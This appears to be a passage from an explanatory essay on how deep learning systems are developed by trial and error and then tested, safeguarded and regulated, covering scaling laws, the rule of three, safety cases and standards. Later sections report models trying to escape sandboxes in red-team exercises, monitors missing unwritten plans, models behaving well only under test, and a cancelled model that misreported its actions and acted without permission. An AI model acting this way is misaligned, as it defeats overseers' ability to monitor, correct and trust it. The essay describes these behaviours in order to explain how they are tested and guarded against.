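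The same thing happens in a network with billions of weights, but nobody can list the effects. Each weight affects many answers, and developers usually cannot tell which weights caused a particular mistake. So they collect more examples of the situation that went wrong, train the model again and repeat the tests, including those it passed before. The repairs to KataGo and to the image defences went through similar cycles.

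Sculley and colleagues also describe a quicker repair, in which developers leave a faulty model alone and train a second one to correct its output. The second model learns to correct the first one's particular errors, so if somebody later improves the first model, the corrections no longer fit and the whole system may get worse.

The optimiser and the network depend on each other too. Rahimi and Recht say that practitioners adjust a network's design until the usual optimisers can train it. A better optimiser may then reach a lower training loss but give worse test results, because developers selected the design to suit the old one. Bownds (2018) quotes François Chollet, then at Google, as saying that people tune learning rates by "folklore and magic spells". Because the parts are so interdependent, copying a complete recipe that has worked before is often reasonable, even for someone who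 cannot explain it.

### Laws for predicting the loss

Developers can nevertheless predict one important result quite well. Within a family of similar networks, the final loss follows a simple formula, called a scaling law. Bartoldson and colleagues used one to plan their robust image networks. For language models, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated in 2022 that

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

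where N is again the number of weights and D is now the number of training tokens.

DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the formula predicts a loss of 1.99. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, so about the same amount could train a network with 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula predicts 1.94. DeepMind trained this smaller model, Chinchilla, and it outperformed Gopher on most tasks. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from a published graph and got different constants for the formula. With these constants, the predicted loss is still lower for the smaller model, but by only about half as much.

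A scaling law lets developers replace many large training runs with small ones. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The prediction was for average loss on text like the training text, and the variant that lost 16 points of accuracy shows that loss can be a very poor guide to accuracy after a change of design.

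Hyperparameters can also carry over from small models to large ones. Suppose each update moves every weight by about η, the learning rate, which is roughly true of optimisers like AdamW. If the changes all push a unit's sum in the same direction, the sum moves in proportion to ηn, where n is the number of inputs. Doubling n therefore doubles the effect of an update unless the developer halves η. A learning rate of 0.008 that works for layers 256 units wide becomes 0.0005 for layers 4,096 units wide. Many tiny changes to a picture can fool a linear classifier because their effects add up in the same way.

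Greg Yang and colleagues worked out such rules for the different parts of a network. In 2022 they tuned a model with 40 million weights and used the same rules to transfer the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The larger model did better than a GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much computation as training it. Theory also helped to correct what researchers had concluded about the new optimisers, whose gains held up once the settings were scaled by such a rule.

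### The case for an emerging theory

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, accept much of Rahimi's description. They write that developers found today's methods "largely through trial and error" and that theory plays little part in daily practice. But they argue that a theory, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging. They cite as evidence scaling laws, the transfer of settings, simplified networks whose training can be solved exactly, and similarities between networks trained on different tasks.

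One of their examples concerns how steeply the loss can curve. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature h, the gradient at a distance w from the lowest point is h · w. A step of gradient descent changes w to

w − η · h · w = (1 − η · h) · w

If h is greater than 2/η, the factor in brackets is below −1, and each step lands farther from the minimum, on the opposite side. With a learning rate of 0.01, this happens at curvatures above 200. In experiments, however, the steepest curvature rises to about 2/η and then stays close to that value while the loss continues to fall. Later work explained that the curvature of a real valley varies, and the growing oscillations push the weights towards flatter ground.

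Researchers can check this precise prediction, and it changed how they think about the learning rate, which helps determine where training goes as well as how fast. The result holds for gradient descent on all the training data at once. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has fully extended it to the small random batches and adaptive optimisers that developers use.

Other parts of the theory have similar gaps. Nobody can reliably derive the exponents in a scaling law from the data and the design. The rules for transferring settings come from calculations about infinitely wide networks, and these calculations do not fully explain why the rules work at practical widths. Nguyen contrasts such results with the theory of gravity, which covers both falling stones and the Moon, whereas most predictions about deep learning hold only in conditions close to those in which researchers found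 them.

Thermodynamics came decades after the steam engine, so LeCun can fairly count this work as support. It is also the kind of work Rahimi and Recht asked for, and it progresses largely through controlled experiments.

The theory's aim matters more for brittleness than its current gaps do. Simon and colleagues prioritise accurate predictions of average behaviour over rigorous bounds on the worst case. With a complete theory of this kind, a developer could work out which learning rate to use and what loss to expect, avoiding much of today's trial and error. But the resulting network could still misclassify a sloth as a race car. Conversely, proving that one finished network resists small changes does not show how to design the next one. The need for trial and error and the lack of guarantees are therefore partly separate problems.

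### Experiments run by AI agents

AI agents now carry out part of this work, according to the companies that build them. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and the estimate relied on ratings made by Anthropic's own models.

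OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people choose the priorities. Its agents still needed human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that took them four to eight hours. No outsider has confirmed either company's figures.

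An agent that proposes a change, trains a model, measures the result and keeps the best version still works by trial and error, but with less effort per trial. It can therefore run more trials, which increases the effect of luck. Among 10,000 useless variants with the same scatter of 0.3 points, the best would look about 1.2 points better than the original, compared with 0.7 for 50 variants. An agent that reports only its best score would therefore produce more convincing false improvements than a person can.

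The same agents could also repeat each promising result with new random seeds, tune the baseline as carefully as the new method, and remove parts of a method one at a time to see which matter. Researchers often skip this work because it takes time and rarely produces a new record. If agents did it routinely, they would supply the controlled experiments that Rahimi and Recht wanted and give theorists more regularities to explain. The companies' figures measure how much work agents do, but do not separate experiments that seek a higher score from those that test why a score went up.

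## How systems are tested and approved without a proof

A developer who has found a good design by trial and error still has to decide whether to release it. Proofs rarely cover more than a small part of what the system must do, so the developer has to rely on tests, on safeguards that limit the damage from errors, and on a judgement that the two together are enough.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system passes n independent trials without a failure. If it fails each trial with probability p, its chance of passing all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that still leaves a 5% chance of such a result satisfies

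(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a developer who runs 1,000 trials without a failure can claim with 95% confidence that the system fails at most about 3 times in 1,000. If one of the trials had failed, the limit would rise to about 4.7 in 1,000.

For a system that runs continuously, testers count hours instead of trials. Aircraft engineers commonly require that a critical function fail no more than once in a billion hours. Testing this directly would take 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years on one machine or 342 years on a thousand. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded in 1993 that nobody can establish such reliability for software by testing.

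Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini came to a similar conclusion that year by asking what a long run without failures says about the future. Suppose a tester starts with no reason to favour one failure rate λ over another. After t hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is

∫ t · e^(−λt) · e^(−λt) dλ = t / (2t) = 1/2

A year without failures justifies only 50% confidence that the next year will also be free of them. To be much more confident, the tester needs other strong evidence, such as a very simple design or a proof, and large neural networks offer little of either.

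Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need about 275 million miles without a death to show that it does no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Waymo's 200 million miles fall short of both totals.

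These totals also hold only if the system stays the same. A software update introduced the fault that made Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses, so miles driven before the update were no evidence about that fault. A developer who adds miles driven after an update to the earlier total assumes that the update did no harm.

### Ten pictures a second

Lohn compared the accuracy of image classifiers with the failure rates that industries tolerate. In aviation, these range from about one failure in a thousand hours for the least critical functions to one in a billion for the most critical. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour. If every misclassified picture counts as a failure, even the least strict aviation level allows only one error in 36 million pictures, an accuracy of about 0.99999997. The least strict level for cars is a thousand times stricter. By the rule of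 three, demonstrating the accuracy required for the least strict aviation level would take about 108 million independent pictures without an error.

Counting every error as a failure is too strict for most systems. A car, for example, can compare successive pictures of the same object. Suppose a network misreads 10% of pictures, its errors are independent, and only ten errors in a row are dangerous. Such a run would occur about three times in a million hours, which is far better than the least strict aviation level. But successive pictures are so similar that the network may misread all ten, in which case combining them doesn't help. The actual risk is somewhere between these two cases, and measuring it requires data from complete systems.

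The standards also rely less on numbers than the table of failure rates suggests. Lohn quotes an American military standard, MIL-STD-882E, under which the failure probability of a software function "cannot be based on historical data". The aviation software standard DO-178C contains a similar warning. In practice, developers of ordinary software must do more reviews and tests to meet a stricter level, but nobody measures whether the finished program fails once in a billion hours.

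### When the inputs change

The rule of three holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) calls the distribution of the inputs a system receives in use the operational profile.

Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of pictures of dry roads and 5% of pictures of snowy ones. If 1% of the pictures show snow, it fails 0.149% of the time. If a harsh winter or a move to another city raises the share of snow to 20%, the same model fails 1.08% of the time, about seven times as often. More testing on the original mix of pictures would not have changed this.

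An attacker can replace the profile with a single picture that the model gets wrong. If the attacker sends that picture every time, the failure rate is 100%, whatever the model scored on a million other pictures. Goodfellow and Papernot compare the problem to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark about ordinary programs, that testing shows the presence of bugs but never their absence.

Lohn suggests setting separate failure rates for inputs at different distances from the training data, from familiar to very distant, and estimating how often each kind of input will occur. This would work for conditions such as snow if somebody could measure both the failure rates and the frequencies, but it would not work against an attacker, who decides how often each kind of input occurs.

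### Safeguards around a fallible model

Since tests alone cannot guarantee a low failure rate, developers combine them with measures that find faults early or limit the harm they do.

In **stress tests**, the developer tries the system in rare or difficult conditions, such as blurred pictures, patients from another hospital or simulated near-collisions. This reveals faults that don't show up in an average score, but only in conditions that somebody has thought of. Programmers of ordinary software can check which lines of code their tests have run, and researchers have devised similar measures for networks, based on which units the tests activate. Bensalem and colleagues object that a unit, unlike a line of code, has no clear meaning of its own, so activating a high share of units may have nothing to do with safety.

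Developers use "red teams" to try to make a system fail before outsiders do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models that try to escape from its training environment and reach the internet. A successful attack shows the developer what to repair, but a failed attack doesn't prove the system is secure, because the attack may only have been weak.

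Some detectors of unfamiliar input compare a new input with the training data, while others use the model's confidence or its internal values. False alarms are a problem when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the familiar ones. It raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones. Even a perfect detector is useful only if the system has something safe to do after an alarm. Lohn's example is a car without a steering wheel, which cannot hand control to a sleeping passenger and must decide for itself whether to swerve.

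**Limits on operation.** A company may keep its cars off snowy roads or allow an AI agent to read email but not send it. Under the car standard ISO 26262, this kind of limit can lower the requirement a function must meet. The standard assigns each function a level from A to D based on how severe the harm could be, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. Only functions with the worst rating on all three are assigned D. According to Lohn, unprompted airbag deployment is one of them. Making the situation rare, or easy for the driver to control, can lower the requirement from D to B, but the second option isn't available for a car without a driver. The limits also fail when conditions change before the operator notices, as in the Atlanta floods.

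In a staged release, the developer gives a system to a few users and watches for problems before giving it to more. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. However, small stages catch only common faults. A failure that happens once in 10,000 uses has about a 90% chance of not appearing in the first thousand, but will occur about a hundred times in the first million.

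**Monitoring and rollback.** Developers can monitor a system for signs of failure during use, and stop it or return to an earlier version if they find any. OpenAI now monitors all internal use of its most capable models when they can operate tools. It acknowledges that a monitor may miss a plan that the model doesn't write out in its reasoning. A rollback repairs only the software and cannot undo a payment or an email that an agent has already sent.

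### Two components and a shared error

Combining components can produce a system more reliable than any of its parts. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and the car hits an obstacle only if both miss it. If their failures are independent, the probability is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Lohn notes that car engineers may build a level D function from two level B components for this reason, provided that the components are independent.

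As with two AI systems that share errors, even a small share of misses with a common cause can undo most of the gain from a second sensor. If a tenth of each sensor's misses come from a fault in the computer that reads both, they miss together at least once in 10,000 obstacles, a hundred times as often as multiplying their miss rates would suggest. Adding a third sensor to the same computer would not help.

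Components can fail together even without a common part, because some inputs are hard for all of them. Suppose 1% of obstacles are hard to see, and each of two sensors misses a tenth of those but none of the others. Each sensor then misses one obstacle in 1,000 overall. Even if the sensors' misses on hard obstacles are independent of each other, both sensors miss 1% of the hard obstacles, or one obstacle in 10,000 overall.

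In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave the same specification to 27 programmers, who worked separately, and ran the resulting programs on a million test cases. The programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli concluded that, for very reliable systems, engineers would have to observe the joint failures of two components to show that they fail independently, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

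OpenAI describes its safeguards as layers, so that if one fails, others can help. The benefit depends on whether the layers fail independently. A model able to get past its sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs, might also be more able to deceive the monitor, so both layers could fail together.

### Do companies test for attacks?

*Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), by Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, reports interviews with 28 organisations. Twenty-five said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Many security staff knew how to protect ordinary software but not how to test a model against altered inputs or poisoned data.

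In "Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy" (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues examined what keeps practitioners from defending machine-learning systems against attacks. Their 21 interviews with practitioners pointed to little training in security, difficulty in judging how serious the risk was, and organisations that gave nobody a reason to deal with it. Developers who do not know how likely an attack is can hardly justify a defence that reduces accuracy or needs more computing time.

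Some of this neglect may be reasonable. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse et al., 2024) surveyed 271 practitioners and found that research often assumes attackers have information they would rarely get in practice. A bank that lets nobody see its model or submit unlimited queries has less reason to fear an attack that needs both. But the survey asked how companies use AI, so it does not show that their systems would resist a realistic attacker.

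The samples are small or not randomly chosen, so they cannot show what share of all companies test for attacks. They also mostly predate agents that read web pages and email, and these agents are much easier for outsiders to attack. The largest developers now test for attacks, as the experiments on Gemini show, but their practices are a poor guide to those of the many firms that build products on their models.

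### Arguing that a system is safe enough

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The operator makes the argument, and a regulator or another reviewer looks for gaps in it. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power. British offshore oil companies had to adopt it after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

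*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to the most capable AI models, whose developers would have to explain why they consider a system safe enough to develop or deploy. A safety case states the objective, the situations it covers, the evidence, and the argument that connects the evidence to the objective. For a training run, the objective might be that the model does no damage outside the company's computers. The developer could argue that the model has no way out of the sandbox, and support this with red-team results. It could add that a monitor would stop the run if the model did escape, and support this with tests of the monitor.

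Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish four kinds of argument:

- The system is unable to cause a catastrophe, whatever it tries.
- It might be able to, but control measures would prevent it.
- It could cause one despite the controls, but its developers have grounds to trust that it will not.
- Other AI systems, which have proved credible as advisers, judge it to be safe.

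Tests of ability can support the inability argument fairly directly if the testers try hard enough to bring out what the model can do. Trustworthiness is harder to test, because a model may behave well only when it detects that it is being tested. Its behaviour in tests is then not a sample of its behaviour in use, so the rule of three does not apply.

Writing an argument down makes its weak claims easier to find, but no more likely to be true. If a case depends on ten independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. The argument also covers only the dangers its writer chose to list.

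On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published its first guidelines for safety cases on training runs. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they cover reinforcement learning but not the later use of the model. Under the guidelines, developers should remove tasks that reward cheating. They should also hide the model's reasoning from the program that grades its answers, so that the model does not learn to hide its plans. They should use partly trained versions of the model to attack its own sandbox. A monitor should alert a person on call and automatically pause the run before harm occurs, and developers should record what the agents did in logs that nobody can alter.

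The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. One reason it gave is that new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He wanted a model's attempt at a forbidden action to count as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. A log with no escapes is much stronger evidence of safety if it also shows no attempts than if it shows fifty, because each attempt gives the sandbox another chance to fail.

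### A release cancelled after internal tests

The day before it published these guidelines, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its leading model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, that the new model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken. It was also more likely to continue with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

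The decision rested on a comparison of test results. Such a comparison can show that a new model behaves worse than the old one without a proof or a theory of why. It is less suited to showing that a model is safe, because the old model may be unsafe too and both may misbehave in ways the tests do not cover. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the cancellation part of the normal course of business, saying the model would not have been good for users.

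GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI had scrapped the earlier version to establish stronger safeguards. It had separately paused training of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. The day after the release, OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and from there to the public.

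The seven weeks between cancellation and replacement are equally consistent with a real repair and with a model that had only learned to pass the tests its predecessor failed, as happened with the image defences and the Go program. New tests written by people who took no part in the repair would help to distinguish the two.

### What laws and standards require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in medical devices or to select job applicants, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. They must also take measures against errors and faults, such as backup systems, and where appropriate against poisoned data and adversarial examples. The act requires tests against metrics and probabilistic thresholds fixed in advance, but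 the thresholds depend on the system's purpose. These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and a year later for AI built into regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning that assists or works alongside people is more technical. Applicants must describe the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the data cover them, and test how stable the model is under small changes. They must also give a numerical bound on how far performance in use may fall short of performance in tests. Like Hoeffding's inequality, such a bound no longer holds after a distribution shift. The guidance excludes systems that keep learning in service. In November 2025 the agency proposed formal specifications based on this work.

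For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends two earlier standards to AI. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers hazards from a system that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation. A network that overlooks a pedestrian usually falls under ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800 sets out how to manage data, training, testing and monitoring, and calls for an argument that the result is safe. It sets no single accuracy figure that every network must reach. Bensalem and colleagues complained in 2023 that standards offered high-level principles and left concrete methods open to interpretation. The newer documents give more guidance on process, but companies still choose most of the methods and limits.

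Updates are especially hard to regulate in medical devices, because retraining changes the product that the regulator approved. A 2022 law lets the US Food and Drug Administration approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. In the plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. It may then release an update without a new application if the update stays within the plan and passes the agreed tests. For example, a maker of eye-disease software could retrain it for a new camera. This works well for changes the company can foresee, but the agreed test set may not reveal an unexpected shift.

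The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a revised taxonomy of attacks in March 2025. It classifies each attack by the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, and by the stage at which the attack occurs. It covers altered inputs, poisoned data, theft of private information and indirect prompt injection. The taxonomy gives developers and regulators a common vocabulary, and its use is voluntary.

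| Rule or guidance | Legal force | Proof of behaviour | Tests | Documented process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 and related duties | binding from the postponed dates | no | yes | yes |
| European aviation guidance | guidance for applicants | a statistical bound, under assumptions | yes | yes |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | voluntary unless a contract or regulator adopts it | no | yes, largely chosen by the company | yes |
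| US medical-device change plans | optional, binding once approved | no | yes, agreed in advance | yes |
| NIST attack taxonomy | voluntary | no | no | no |

The rules for the most capable general-purpose models rely more on documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. California's law requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to follow what they publish, but it sets no maximum failure rate for models.

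According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has since proposed something closer to a threshold, with companies demonstrating adequate safeguards each time their models are about to exceed a set level of capability. The level would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published values, which come from its internal code, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.
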